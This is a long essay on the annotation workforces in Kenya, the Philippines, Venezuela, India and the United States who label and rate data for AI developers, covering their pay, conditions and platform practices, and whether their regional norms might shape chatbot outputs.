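None of these disputes shows whether Kenyan ideas of harm affected the labels Sama sold to OpenAI. OpenAI chose the subjects and decided what belonged in each category, so the annotators had less freedom than people who rank answers by overall quality. Agents also earned commission for accuracy. In practice, accuracy means giving the label a checker considers correct, so an agent who disagreed with OpenAI's view of a passage had a financial reason to follow it anyway.

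But written categories never cover every case, and some require more judgment than others. People in most countries would agree on how to label a graphic description of child abuse. Hate speech is harder, because a reader has to know which words insult whom. A Kenyan might notice an ethnic insult that an American would miss, and overlook an American one. The quality analysts might not have corrected such mistakes if they came from the same place and read the passage the same way.

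The way Sama organised the work could have strengthened any shared leaning. If the three teams were about equal in size, a dozen or so people labelled all the hate speech. One tired labeller's mistake would largely disappear among thousands of other labels, but if most of the team read a certain kind of remark as harmless, the detector would have learned to let it through.

This could have happened, but Perrigo's documents contain only one case that comes close to the question. In early March 2022 a Sama employee was labelling an erotic story about Batman's sidekick, Robin. The story begins with a rape, but later Robin starts to respond. The employee asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label the story as sexual violence. The document records no answer, and OpenAI declined to comment.

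Her question shows that the categories had gaps and that annotators sent at least some hard cases back to the client. If OpenAI replied, the label reflected its judgement. Otherwise, she or her team had to decide. Either way, the case is not evidence of a Kenyan norm, since an annotator in Ohio could have hesitated over the same story.

A proper test would give the same passages and instructions to annotators in Kenya and the United States. If disagreement were much greater between the two groups than within them, and mostly about hate speech, national norms would be a plausible explanation. Researchers could then train a detector on each group's labels and check whether the two detectors blocked different things. Any influence from this kind of labeling would appear in what ChatGPT refused to show its users.

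## The Philippines and Venezuela: piecework on global platforms

Scale AI, which supplied some of the annotators for InstructGPT, reached most of its overseas workforce through a website called Remotasks, whereas Sama had offices, supervisors and a payroll. People in the Philippines, Kenya, Venezuela and many other countries logged on from home and did tasks for a few cents or a few dollars each. Scale could open the site to a country when it needed workers there and close it overnight, so it is much harder to work out who labelled what than it is for Sama.

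### How Remotasks works

In *AI Is a Lot of Work*, the journalist Dzieza (2023) describes signing up in early 2023. A new worker enters contact details, computer specifications and internet speed, then reaches a "training center" full of courses. Each paid task has its own unpaid course. Workers cannot tell the client or the purpose from names such as Glue Swimsuit and Poster Macadamia. One called GFD Chunking turned out to involve labelling clothes in social media photos.

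Annotators then take a test, which Dzieza passed only after a lot of trial and error. The project's rules had grown to 43 pages through repeated updates. Annotators had to label leggings but not tights, and costumes but not armour. A dress pictured in a photographed magazine counted as real clothing, and so did a shirt reflected in a mirror. Anyone who passes has shown that they can apply the client's idea of clothing instead of their own, and they could probably also set aside their own taste in English for the client's.

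Tasks take from seconds to hours, and most pay between a few cents and several dollars. Scale told Dzieza that its economists set rates according to the project, the skills it needs and the local cost of living. Former employees said the system worked more like a taxi app's surge pricing, with rates that depend on how many annotators are available and how quickly the client wants the data. Workers in the United States generally earned $10 to $25 an hour. Kenyans averaged about $5 to $10 when Remotasks first arrived, but $1 to $3 by early 2023.

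According to MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022), workers on some Scale tasks correct labels made by the company's software, while on others they label from scratch. A second worker then typically reviews their labels. Speed and accuracy both affect pay.

Work comes irregularly because developers want a lot of data before a launch and much less afterwards. A worker can spend hours on unpaid training, complete a dozen tasks and then find that the project has ended. Victor, who joined Remotasks while at university in Nairobi, told Dzieza that he woke every three hours or so to check for new tasks. He once stayed up for 36 hours labelling elbows, knees and heads in pictures of crowds. Workers warn each other about bad tasks in WhatsApp groups, and Victor held video calls to teach others how to do the good ones.

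Workers can also lose everything in their account without much explanation. Dzieza used a virtual private network to see what workers in other countries saw. Scale banned Dzieza's account, presumably for that reason, and kept the roughly $1.50 in it.

Most of the annotators Dzieza met did not know that Remotasks belonged to Scale, since neither company's website mentioned the other. Victor, who learned it from Dzieza, had probably helped to train ChatGPT for about $3 an hour, because the instructions for one of his tasks were nearly identical to OpenAI's. If Kenyan English did reach ChatGPT's prose, this work is a more likely route than the Sama contracts. But Dzieza does not say what the task was, and it could have been more safety labelling. Musau (2024), in *Remotasks users unable to access popular online gig site*, lists copywriting and "AI model training" among the work on the platform,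 so at least some of its users wrote text.

Another Kenyan whom Dzieza spoke to had the job of scoring a chatbot's answers on seven criteria. He had ChatGPT do the scoring, which let him finish $10 tasks in minutes. Labels made this way would pass on ChatGPT's taste and contain almost no information about Kenya's.

### The Philippines

Scale first looked for annotators in the Philippines and Kenya. MIT Technology Review attributes this to low wages, excellent English and a history of outsourcing. The Philippines got public schools that taught in English under American rule, and English is still an official language. Its outsourcing industry now employs well over a million people, many of whom answer calls and messages from American customers.

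Philippine English is therefore fairly close to American English, though it has some expressions of its own. A receptionist in Manila may say "for a while" to mean "please wait". Someone who has worked in a call centre has probably learned which of these expressions puzzle Americans, and might avoid them when writing for an American client. An imprint from the Philippines could exist and still be hard to spot, because so much of it would look American.

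The best-known account of Filipino annotators is the Washington Post investigation of August 2023. Former employees told the Post that at least 10,000 Filipinos worked on Remotasks. Its reporters interviewed 36 current and former freelancers and found that Scale routinely delayed or cancelled payments, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI*.

Rappler's *PH labor inspectors so far unable to monitor Filipinos* (2023) gives daily earnings of $6 to $10, or 341 to 568 pesos. Even the top of that range was just below the minimum wage in Metro Manila, which was then between 573 and 610 pesos a day. Minimum wages are lower outside the capital, so some of the better-paid workers may have earned more than their local minimum. Liljas, in *How AI development fostered a digital ‘sweatshop’*, describes a 26-year-old called Delmar in the southern city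 of Cagayan de Oro, who drew coloured lines along the lanes of a road in 179 images without knowing what the lines were for. This took about an hour and paid around 50 US cents. At that rate he would need 12 hours to make $6.

In September 2023 Scale published a statement about its relationship with Remotasks. The technology journalist Gold reports that the company said it worked with the Global Living Wage Coalition, analysed pay every quarter and had been the victim of "misunderstandings and mischaracterizations". Its rates may well have looked fair, but the complaints were largely about the number of tasks, the length of the unpaid training and whether the money arrived, which also affect a worker's income.

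Most of the Philippine tasks reporters have described involved images. Delmar marked lanes, and Manila Bulletin's *Digital sweatshops* mentions people telling bicycles from trees and full glasses from half-full ones. The Post also found workers editing passages of text so language models like ChatGPT would not produce gibberish. This editing could bring Philippine usage into a chatbot, but nobody has published how many of the 10,000 workers did it.

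OpenAI's InstructGPT survey is still the better evidence that Filipinos wrote and ranked chatbot answers, though they may not have worked through Remotasks.

The investigation soon reached the Philippine Congress. At a budget hearing on 22 September 2023, Representative Raoul Manuel asked what the labour department was doing for Scale's workers. David Suarez, who was presenting the department's budget, replied that its inspectors probably could not check on them because their employer was foreign. The department had around 1,210 inspectors, who had visited 23,420 of the country's roughly 102,000 small, medium and large businesses between January and July. Even if Scale were a Philippine company, they would struggle to inspect the homes in Cagayan de Oro where people did this work. Suarez agreed that Congress needed to legislate.

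A policy brief from Fairwork (2024) explains that most platforms call their workers partners or independent contractors, which excludes them from the protections of the Philippine Labor Code. But in *Ditiangkin v. Lazada*, a case about delivery riders, the court applied two tests of who counts as an employee. One is whether the company selects, pays, controls and can dismiss the worker, and the other is whether the worker depends on it economically. Remotasks sets entrance tests, pays for each task, suspends accounts and issues dozens of pages of rules, so an annotator who lived on its earnings might have a decent case for employee status, though collecting the money from an American company could be difficult.

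Several bills on platform work were before Congress when Fairwork wrote. *PH pushes stronger protection for digital platform workers* reports that the labour department reaffirmed its commitment to workers' rights in June 2026 at the International Labour Conference in Geneva, where decent work on platforms was on the agenda. This commitment is a statement of intent, and it came nearly three years after Suarez told Congress that new rules were necessary.

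### Venezuela

Venezuela had no comparable industry serving English speakers, but it had many graduates with internet connections whose wages had become almost worthless. Falling oil prices in the mid-2010s, political turmoil and sanctions had brought on one of the worst peacetime economic collapses in decades. Earlier governments had expanded education and given laptops to schoolchildren, so many people already had the equipment for online work.

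The collapse coincided with a surge in demand for labels. Around 2017 German carmakers began to spend heavily on self-driving cars, which learn from millions of labelled street images. They wanted labels at least 99% accurate. MIT Technology Review reports an estimate that 200,000 Venezuelans had registered with the platforms Hive Micro and Spare5 by mid-2018, making up 75% of each one's workforce. Many of those accounts may have seen little use, but no other country had nearly as many.

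Scale followed in 2019. It wanted Venezuelans mainly to label lidar data, the laser scans that driverless cars use to measure distances, and it recruited through referral codes and social media. In early 2020 it launched Remotasks Plus, an invitation-only scheme with extra training, bonuses and a minimum hourly wage. Workers soon complained that Scale was undercounting their hours. After a few months it stopped paying for more than 60 hours a week. It cut the bonuses at the start of 2021 and closed the scheme that April, telling workers it had been an experiment. Many said they never got their last payment, while Scale said its records showed no outstanding payments.

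When MIT Technology Review opened a Venezuelan account, a reporter spent two hours on a tutorial and 20 tasks that paid a cent each, and earned 11 cents. Beginners are slow, though, and Scale put average pay in Venezuela at a little over 90 cents an hour. Four 40-hour weeks at that rate come to roughly $145.

Appen, an older platform, served larger technology companies such as Google and Facebook. Oskarina Fuentes joined it as a student of oil and gas engineering and came to depend on it when inflation made the job she had been promised worthless. She moved to Colombia in 2019, became seriously ill and continued labelling from home. At first she averaged $70 a week. As more people joined, she earned only $6 to $8 in some weeks, below the $10 minimum for withdrawals, but an occasional good task paid $300 for a few hours' work. Such tasks were taken within seconds, so she left an alarm running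 overnight and stopped going for walks on weekdays. Rojas's *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain* describes her at 35, still in Colombia and working for five platforms at between 5 and 25 cents a task.

Surveys suggest that Fuentes's education and dependence on the work were typical. In *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America*, Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025) compared workers in three countries using much the same questionnaire of over 100 questions, and interviewed 22 Venezuelans.

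| | Venezuela | Argentina | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 214 | 220 | 477 |
| University degree | 63% | 41% | 43% |
| Platform work is main source of income | 75% | 31% | 34% |
| Average monthly earnings from it | $70 | $83 | $112 |
| Spend the earnings on necessities | 68% | 20% | 34% |

The Venezuelans were the best educated of the three groups, often in engineering or computing, and earned the least. They accepted tasks that others refused, such as solving 1,000 captchas (puzzles websites use to keep out bots) for $0.50 to $1.50. In Argentina, people with other jobs mostly used the platforms to save some dollars.

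Whether $70 was good pay depends on which local wage it is compared with. A Venezuelan worker in Global Voices' *Latin America* (2024) recalled monthly salaries of $30, which he could earn in a day online. But Tubaro and colleagues cite an average wage of $138 for 2022, about twice what their respondents made online. Wages in Venezuela changed so much during these years that both figures could be right. The online pay also came in dollars, which held their value as the bolívar fell. Equal Times' *Venezuelan microworkers in the shadows of production and the public sphere* gives survival as the workers' main motive and reports that many felt safer earning at home during the pandemic.

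*Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues, 2024), an overlapping study, counts 283 Venezuelan questionnaires and 19 interviews, and puts the share of graduates at "over half". The two studies have similar findings, but they are not independent because both drew on Microworkers and Clickworker. Both also paid people to answer the questionnaire as an online task, which would favour those who used the platforms most. Neither sampled Remotasks or Appen, where pay may have differed.

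Williams, De Los Santos and colleagues surveyed 100 people in 16 countries for *Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean* and found that they nevertheless took pride in their digital labour.

### English through a translator

Most of what Venezuelans are known to have labelled could not have affected a chatbot's English. Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, studied three platforms in Venezuela between 2020 and 2021, giving them invented names. They interviewed 31 workers and collected 210 sets of instructions, including some from an Argentine outsourcing firm. One platform supplied labelled images for self-driving cars, and an outline around a lorry contains no English for a model to copy. Another had people enter data and check search engine results. The third handled images, text and video for content moderation, and transcribed text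 for online shops.

But some of the instructions concerned language. In one task, workers gave texts a safety label ("Sexually Explicit, Suggestive, Non-Sexual"). In another, they played an AI assistant and answered a user's questions from a set of facts. That amounts to writing example answers, but it is unclear whether the replies were in English or whether any were used to train a chatbot like ChatGPT, which came out more than a year after the fieldwork ended.

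Spanish speakers who did English text work would probably still have had little effect on vocabulary, because many of them worked through a translator. Miceli and Posada found that workers used Google Translate to read instructions and wrote guides for each other in Spanish. Tubaro and colleagues found that workers relied heavily on translators to finish tasks faster. Fuentes needed no help with product categories she had seen hundreds of times, but she got stuck on a moderation test when the videos would not load and the English captions were full of slang.

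A worker like her might have to choose between a chatbot answer that says "kindly send the form" and one that says "please send the form". In Spanish both may come out as *por favor, envíe el formulario*. She can still prefer the shorter or more polite answer, but she can't favor "kindly" because the translation hides it from her. If she writes an answer in Spanish and pastes in the translation, the English wording comes mostly from Google, though the order of the argument and the level of formality are hers.

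So Venezuelan annotators are unlikely to be the reason a chatbot overuses an English word. Their influence would more likely show in a chatbot's Spanish, or in what a filter treats as offensive, because opinions survive translation better than word choice does. Even there, the work gave them little room to influence the result. Miceli and Posada conclude that instructions imposed the client's way of seeing things, and that workers who depended on the money avoided questioning those instructions. Tubaro and colleagues' interviewees went further and researched their clients to find out what they wanted.

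### March 2024: Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan

Scale's work was already moving between countries. In 2022 MIT Technology Review found that Venezuela's share of logins to Remotasks was falling, while Scale was advertising in Kenya and running training camps in Nairobi. Joe, a Kenyan, had been teaching at such camps since 2019, with 50 new recruits every two weeks. By the end of 2022 his former students were finding their task queues empty, and Scale then closed the camps. Colleagues he had met online told him the work was going to Nepal, India and the Philippines.

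Those who stayed on Remotasks first had trouble with their pay. In *Impact of Remotasks' Closure on Kenyan Workers*, Okinyi (2024) collected testimony from people who had lost their accounts. Okinyi had worked for both Remotasks and Sama, and now campaigns for such workers. In December 2023 AirTM, the service that paid them, announced an investigation into money earned through Remotasks, and workers could no longer withdraw their earnings. Some weeks later AirTM froze accounts, saying the funds had been improperly obtained, and returned the money to Remotasks.

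Wanga (2024), in *Popular online gig site Remotasks ceases Kenyan operations*, quotes an email telling Kenyans that Remotasks was ending operations in their "current location" from 8 March. The email gave no specific reason and promised payment for completed work. People who tried to log in saw a message that the site had blocked them, and one complained on X of losing a $45 balance. Okinyi interviewed one man who could not pay his rent and moved in with a friend, and another who could not afford his sick child's medical bills.

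According to Gold, the news site Rest of World reported that Scale cut off Nigeria and Pakistan in the same month as Kenya. Many workers found out only when they tried to log in. Scale had also blocked new sign-ups in several other countries, including India, Thailand, Vietnam and Poland.

Scale's explanations are hard to reconcile. A spokesperson told Rest of World that the closures were part of "enhanced security protocols" and that an administrative error had caused the lack of notice. Later, in its reply to Rojas, the company acknowledged that it had reduced its presence in Kenya, but said it had closed labellers' accounts for breaking its rules and had paid for all completed tasks. Individual rule-breaking would not explain an email that gave a location as the reason.

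Widespread fraud might explain both. Dzieza had already found Kenyans renting proxy servers and buying fake identity documents to appear to be in better-paid countries. Victor was earning double the Kenyan rate by appearing to work from Malaysia. Scale may have decided that shutting out whole countries was easier than checking individual accounts, and AirTM's investigation is consistent with that. But this is a guess, and a company that wanted to move to cheaper or more convenient countries could also have cited security. Kenya's Data Labelers Association, which disputes that everyone was paid, told Rojas it was considering legal action.

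Two years later, Nigerians still had little access. *Nigeria's AI Training Workers Are Being Locked Out* (Okeke, 2026) reports that Outlier, Scale's better-paid platform, rejected Nigerian phone numbers at registration, although it offered limited work in Yoruba and Hausa. Speakers of Yoruba and Hausa might influence how a chatbot writes those languages, but would hardly affect its English. The vendor Telus Digital advertised a job evaluating English in Nigeria, but workers said it seldom gave its more valuable projects to Nigerian accounts. There seems to be much less reporting on what happened to the Pakistanis.

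In July 2025, a month after Meta invested in the company, Scale planned to cut its contractor workforce further. The Straits Times' *Scale AI to Cut 14% of Staff After Meta's $18b Investment* (2025) reports that Scale would stop working with 500 of its thousands of contractors worldwide, but does not specify the countries.

Comparing chatbots trained before and after the March 2024 closures could mislead, because Kenyans were losing work more than a year earlier and some people carried on afterwards under other names. AlgorithmWatch found a WhatsApp group called "Remotask Accounts", run from a Kenyan phone number, that offered Outlier accounts registered in the United States, Canada and the Philippines. In schemes like these, the account owner and the person doing the tasks split the pay. Scale's records could therefore attribute rankings to a Filipino when someone in Nairobi had made them.

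## India: annotation centres and rural workforces

Indian annotators work both in supervised offices, as Sama's staff did in Nairobi, and at home for platforms such as Appen. Many Indians also earn money by speaking, reading or writing in Hindi, Bengali and dozens of smaller languages. Buyers of that work want the speaker's own way of talking, whereas a foreign company that sends street images or English text to Tamil Nadu usually wants the same labels someone in Texas would make.

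### Offices in small towns

Indian outsourcing firms have been moving work from cities such as Bengaluru and Chennai to much smaller towns, where staff and space cost less. The industry calls this "cloud farming", according to the BBC's *Why AI is being trained in rural India*. NextWealth has 5,000 employees in 11 small-town offices. About 60% of them are women, and about 70% of the company's work comes from the United States. At Desicrew, founded in 2005, around 70% of the staff are women. AI makes up 30 to 40% of its business, and much of that work is turning recorded speech into text. iMerit is based in San Jose and has hubs in Kolkata, Bengaluru and Coimbatore. Mint reports that it now uses doctors, engineers and linguists on some projects.

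NextWealth pays $275 to $550 a month, according to *Rural India powers global AI models* (2026), an AFP report carried by The Star. The founder of another vendor, Tika Data, told Context in early 2023 that 15,000 to 25,000 rupees ($183 to $305) was a very good salary in a village, where women had few other opportunities. He had moved to small towns to cut costs, because clients paid little for simple work. Many annotators see the job as an advance. One NextWealth employee, the first graduate in her family, told AFP that the job had given her more financial independence.

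BehanBox's *India’s AI Boom Runs On Women’s Unpaid Care And Cognitive Labour* (2026) gives a much bleaker account. It describes offices where people do 120 tasks an hour with strict limits on bathroom breaks, and cites research which found that iMerit gave women from indigenous Adivasi communities its lowest-paid and most monotonous work. One woman left a Chennai company after 18 months because she saw no future in the role, then applied for 20 jobs in eight months and got none.

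Most of the office work that reporters describe could not affect a chatbot's prose. Indu Nadarajan labels road markings, headlights and animals for NextWealth. Her colleague Dhanalakshmi Vijay corrects a shopping model when it confuses a denim jacket with a navy shirt. NextWealth's managing director told the BBC that every model, including "a ChatGPT-like system", needs human labels, but this does not show that her staff have worked on ChatGPT.

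The size of the workforce is uncertain. The Star quotes an estimate by the American company Scry AI that India's villages and small towns have at least 200,000 annotators, roughly half the world's total. The claim that this is half the total is hard to believe. Oxford Economics put the American workforce at about 200,000, and China counted 140,000 in seven cities. Adding 200,000 rural Indians makes 540,000, and the rural Indians are 37% of that, even before counting annotators in Kenya, the Philippines and India's own cities.

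Simple labelling may also be losing value. Executives told Outlook Business that models can now generate or pre-label much of the data, which has pushed down the price of repetitive work. They said people with medical training can earn considerably more by labelling scans.

### Work at home

Context reported in 2023 that India had about 50,000 freelancers on platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Clickworker, compared with 20,000 full-time staff at vendors. Influencers promote the platforms on YouTube and LinkedIn. BehanBox found one influencer promising 100,000 rupees a month for part-time work from a mobile phone, about twice NextWealth's top salary.

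Some of the work has moved from offices into homes. ThePrint visited labelling companies in Noida and Gurugram, on the edge of Delhi, and reports that many start-ups have given up their offices to save on rent. The Star's *Where AI is creating jobs for humans* (2026) reports that some people in the southern city of Karur earn extra money at weekends by strapping iPhones to their heads and filming themselves as they chop vegetables or make the bed.

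Freelancers also have less legal protection. BehanBox reports that India's new labour codes treat them as independent contractors, so they have no automatic right to a minimum wage, maternity benefits or safe conditions. Organising is difficult because the work is scattered. Someone in the town of Chittoor may work for a start-up in Hyderabad that labels data for a company in London. A union organiser in Chennai said even finding the large sites was hard, because companies keep subcontracting and relocating the work.

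### How much an annotator gets to decide

In *Whose AI Dream?*, Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022) studied who decides what an Indian annotator's label should be. The three Google researchers interviewed 25 annotators in India (14 men and 11 women), 10 annotation managers in six countries, and 12 people, mostly engineers, whose work relied on labelled data. They held the interviews by video between December 2020 and July 2021 and compared the transcripts to find common themes.

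All 25 annotators had degrees in engineering or technology, which their employers required. One manager explained that a degree was a quick way to check that applicants could read English and use a computer. A recruitment agency found the annotators, and most of them labelled images or video for self-driving cars, so they do not represent Indian annotators in general.

Annotators followed the client's guideline, and the client's definitions also applied at every stage of checking. Each quality analyst checked every label from four or five annotators. A senior analyst then checked a sample, and a project manager did a final check before delivery. By then accuracy, which meant agreement with the client, as it did at Sama, was usually around 98%, and some companies demanded no errors.

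One annotator's team had to label grass beside a road. The client rejected the work because the team had not separated dry grass from gravel, although this was not in the guideline. The annotator pointed out that the distinction sometimes made no difference, for instance when a fence kept the car well away from both. People dismissed his objection as laziness.

Targets left little time for such arguments. Another annotator's daily quota rose from 30 images to 40, then 50, then 65. Redoing rejected images did not count towards her quota, and none of the annotators received overtime pay. The people who used the labels knew little or nothing about who had made them, so some developers may be unable to say whose norms are in their data.

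Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Making Data Work Count*, found much the same pressure in two small-town Indian offices. One of the researchers spent 160 hours there in the summer of 2022, sitting beside annotators and talking to 30 of them. On a mapping project, staff tested the task and found 50 an hour realistic, but the client still expected 60 to 70.

Teju, who matched products for a price-comparison project, could not tell whether one item was a film or a video game. Her colleagues were unsure too, and one advised her to press "Skip Task", because a wrong answer would lower their accuracy score and get them a lecture. Such skipping makes it less likely that annotators' regional background unintentionally shows in the labels. Local knowledge can affect a label most when the guideline doesn't settle a case, and annotators had reason to skip those cases.

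But annotators also turned their screens towards their neighbours to ask for a second opinion. If the neighbours share a local way of reading something, this habit would spread it through the whole team. In the cases Chandhiramowuli and colleagues describe, local knowledge was mostly no help, because the annotators were trying to tell Coke from Dr Pepper on blurry video from shops thousands of miles away.

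I would be wary of stretching either study to chatbots, if only because a 98% target assumes that somebody knows the right answer.

InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, so no checker could have held them to 98%. An Indian annotator who ranks chatbot answers probably has more freedom to follow her own taste than one who outlines lorries. A later section describes an experiment on which words Indian participants prefer. There seems to be little published evidence of how many Indians rank English answers for foreign developers, though the InstructGPT survey found one Indian annotator.

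### Harmful content

Reporting on Indians who judge harmful material is mostly about social media. In November 2026 the Hindi newspaper Dainik Bhaskar described a woman in rural Madhya Pradesh, whom it called Sonia, who checks images and videos of child sexual abuse. She earns about 20,000 rupees a month (roughly $220) and reviews about 1,500 items a day at 19 seconds each, which leaves almost no time for a break in an eight-hour shift. She has developed migraines, anxiety and nightmares. The newspaper examined her appointment letter and confidentiality agreement, 16 pages in all, and found nothing about how she would get help if the work harmed her.

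About 70,000 people did this work in 2021, at least half of them women and four in five from rural or marginalised communities, according to figures that Dainik Bhaskar attributes to Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's trade body. The total may cover all annotators, not just moderators, since Context reported 50,000 freelance and 20,000 full-time annotators, which adds up to the same number.

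Time pressure can change moderators' decisions as well as harm the moderators themselves. BehanBox quotes a 28-year-old moderator who would never recommend showing a post to fewer people, because that option took longer than others and would hurt performance scores. The article discusses moderators at companies such as Accenture and L&T but includes no reply from either. A filter trained on decisions like these could pick up a bias caused by time pressure rather than Indian values.

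### When the buyer wants a regional trace

A regional trace is intended when a client pays for local speech or knowledge and would consider the data faulty without it. The argument about chatbots' English is about unintended traces, which occur when the client wants its own norms applied but the annotators' norms influence the labels anyway.

Karya, a Bengaluru organisation that began as a Microsoft project, sells data that is meant to reflect the people who produce it. NDTV reports that people read simple sentences aloud in their mother tongue, and AI systems learn from the recordings to understand Indian languages and accents. According to TIME, Karya pays at least $5 an hour and passes on the proceeds to workers if it resells their data.

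Karya's hourly rate is high, but its workers get few hours. Microsoft's *Village by village, creating the building blocks for AI tools* describes a worker who earned 2,000 rupees, about $25, for some five hours spread over 11 days. She seems typical. Karya's *End of The Year 2025* (2025) reports 134,565 workers, 58.1% of them women, and $3.2 million in wages to date, which averages $24 each, or just under five hours at $5 an hour. NextWealth pays only about $1.40 to $2.75 an hour, assuming 25 eight-hour days a month, but its lowest-paid employee earns over 11 times as much in a month as the average Karya worker has earned in total.

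In some projects, Karya pays people for their judgement as well as their speech. For Sanmati, 20,000 low-income women in eight states helped to identify gender bias in six Indian languages. For Samiksha, Karya collected more than 20,000 realistic chatbot questions about subjects such as health or money, and used them to test models in 11 Indian languages. Paid users, experts and automated scoring contributed to the results. Samiksha is the closest of these projects to rating chatbot answers, but it is meant to evaluate models, so it changes a chatbot only if a developer acts on the findings.

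Work in Indian languages is often for local products. In Mumbai, BehanBox met Muskan, a former teacher who records scripts at home for a women's health chatbot and practises sounding concerned or urgent. The chatbot's future users include women from her neighbourhood. But foreign developers also buy Indian-language data. Karya lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among its partners, but doesn't specify what each received. A chatbot could therefore show deliberate Indian influence in its Hindi but none in its English.

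A client that wants local judgement still has to decide which local people to ask. *GENDIS* (2026), a dataset of YouTube comments about gender from India, Kenya and Nigeria, used three annotators from each country to label that country's comments. The three Indians knew English, Hindi and Bengali and were partly familiar with some other Indian languages, so they might miss an insult that a Tamil speaker would catch. They earned 400 rupees a day, about $4.40, which is less than Karya pays for an hour.

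### A caste insult under an American guideline

Indian universities reserve places for disadvantaged castes and tribes, so many Indians would read the invented comment "He's a quota doctor. Get a second opinion" as a caste insult, meaning that the man owes his degree to his background and cannot be any good. An American might think the doctor has to see a certain number of patients a day and rushes his appointments.

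Suppose an American company sends this comment and 999 others to an office in Tamil Nadu and asks the annotators to mark hate speech. Its guideline defines hate speech as an attack on someone's race, religion, sex, sexuality, disability or nationality, and leaves out caste because nobody thought of it.

The annotator recognises the caste insult and marks it as hate speech. The quality analyst recognises it too, but caste is not on the list, so he changes the label and records an error. The annotator's accuracy target is 98%, which allows her 20 errors in 1,000 comments. If ten of those comments are caste insults, marking them as hate speech accounts for half of the errors she is allowed. Next time she will probably mark such a comment as harmless, or skip it.

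If the annotator marks the comment as harmless, a filter trained on her labels learns to let the insult through. Her label then reflects an American reading of the comment, even though only Indians handled it, so anyone who judged the data by where the office is would be wrong about whose view it reflects. If she skips the comment, the filter learns nothing from it.

She could also ask her team leader, who could ask the client. If the client adds caste to the guideline, her knowledge will reach the filter as an official rule, and annotators in Manila will have to apply it too.

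Indian culture would influence the labels unintentionally only if the guideline were vaguer, perhaps forbidding attacks on any "social group". The annotator and the analyst could then both count caste as a social group without asking anyone, and the label would stand unless the client happened to check it and disagreed.

In a project about Indian hate speech, an annotator who did not flag the comment about the quota doctor would be the one making the error. GPAI's *Crowdsourcing annotations for harmful content classifiers* (2025) describes one such project, which used labelled tweets to train a classifier for political hate speech in India.

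## The United States: domestic raters and paid specialists

Americans do most of the same kinds of annotation as people in Kenya, the Philippines and India, including labelling abusive material. Rachael Sawyer, for example, helps train Google's AI to filter out hateful and violent content. She works for GlobalLogic, a vendor owned by the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi. GlobalLogic's raters on the Google contract are all based in the United States. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) describes Sawyer and several colleagues who were trying to organise.

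### Google's raters

Ricardo Levario had worked in elementary schools for almost a decade when he heard from a LinkedIn recruiter looking for teachers. In May 2023 he became one of GlobalLogic's first 25 "super raters", grading and rewriting AI answers and drafting detailed instructions for training Google's products. By that summer GlobalLogic was hiring up to 20 people a week and had brought in staffing agencies to find more.

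In 2025 generalist raters started at $16 an hour. Super raters, who usually have a master's degree or a doctorate, got $20 or more for the same kind of work. People hired through agencies earned about two-thirds as much as their colleagues. GlobalLogic had about 1,800 raters in January 2025 and 1,400 by May, after laying off hundreds. An organiser at the Alphabet Workers Union estimates that Google may use as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors, but Google publishes no figure.

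These raters work on Gemini, among other projects. If Google trained Gemini on their rewrites, some of the chatbot's wording comes from American teachers and graduates. Americans probably wouldn't notice, because it would look like ordinary English to them, but a Nigerian or British reader might.

A rater in Texas complained that GlobalLogic expected 97% accuracy, using documents that did not cover the range of answers the job involved. The complaint appears in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity. As at Sama, a target like this gives raters a reason to guess what the checker would say.

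The raters' expertise may also matter less than their degrees suggest. Until late 2024, Google encouraged raters to skip specialised answers if they lacked "critical expertise". It then began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood, so a former schoolteacher could have judged an answer about heart medication.

In January 2025 Levario and other union members sent colleagues a survey about pay and conditions. Two weeks later GlobalLogic banned the use of its internal social channels during working hours, and then fired him. Eidelson (2025), in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*, reports that the union took the case to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces the right to organise. Google replied that Hitachi employs the raters and is responsible for their conditions.

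In April 2026 the NLRB rejected a similar argument about other contract staff, finding that Google and Accenture were joint employers of a group of writers and design analysts. Google can now contest that ruling in court (Bloomberg Law, *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling*, 2026). Accenture had already moved much of its Google work abroad. One of its writers told Fortune (2023) that the US staff on the contract would fall from about 130 to 40, and that they had been told to train their replacements in the Philippines and India.

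### Pay and conditions at other vendors

The union's report draws on a survey of 160 US data workers at 28 vendors between April and July 2025, and on interviews with 15 of them. Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize employed the most respondents. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid.

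These figures probably make the work look somewhat worse than it is. The union tested the questionnaire on its own members, then distributed it through social media and workers' networks, which is likely to over-represent people with grievances. But the median pay is close to GlobalLogic's starting wage, so it is unlikely to be far off for ordinary raters.

Independent contractors reported median pay of $20.50 an hour, nearly the same as full-time employees and well above the $14.60 that part-time employees earned. But about 56% of contractors were not paid for time spent in training, compared with 10% of full-time employees, and contractors have no legal right to a minimum wage or overtime.

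Outlier, Scale AI's platform for chatbot work, uses contractors. AlgorithmWatch interviewed more than 50 people on four continents who had worked for Outlier or its competitors, and nearly all of them wrote prompts or evaluated answers for language models. One former Outlier worker told union researchers about having five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. On other projects, a task expired when its time ran out, and the worker was paid nothing for it.

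Deadlines like these could influence a chatbot's style regardless of its raters' regional English, and would put the same pressure on raters in Ohio and Manila. Someone with five minutes to compare two long answers may well choose the one with clear headings and a confident opening, whether or not its content is better.

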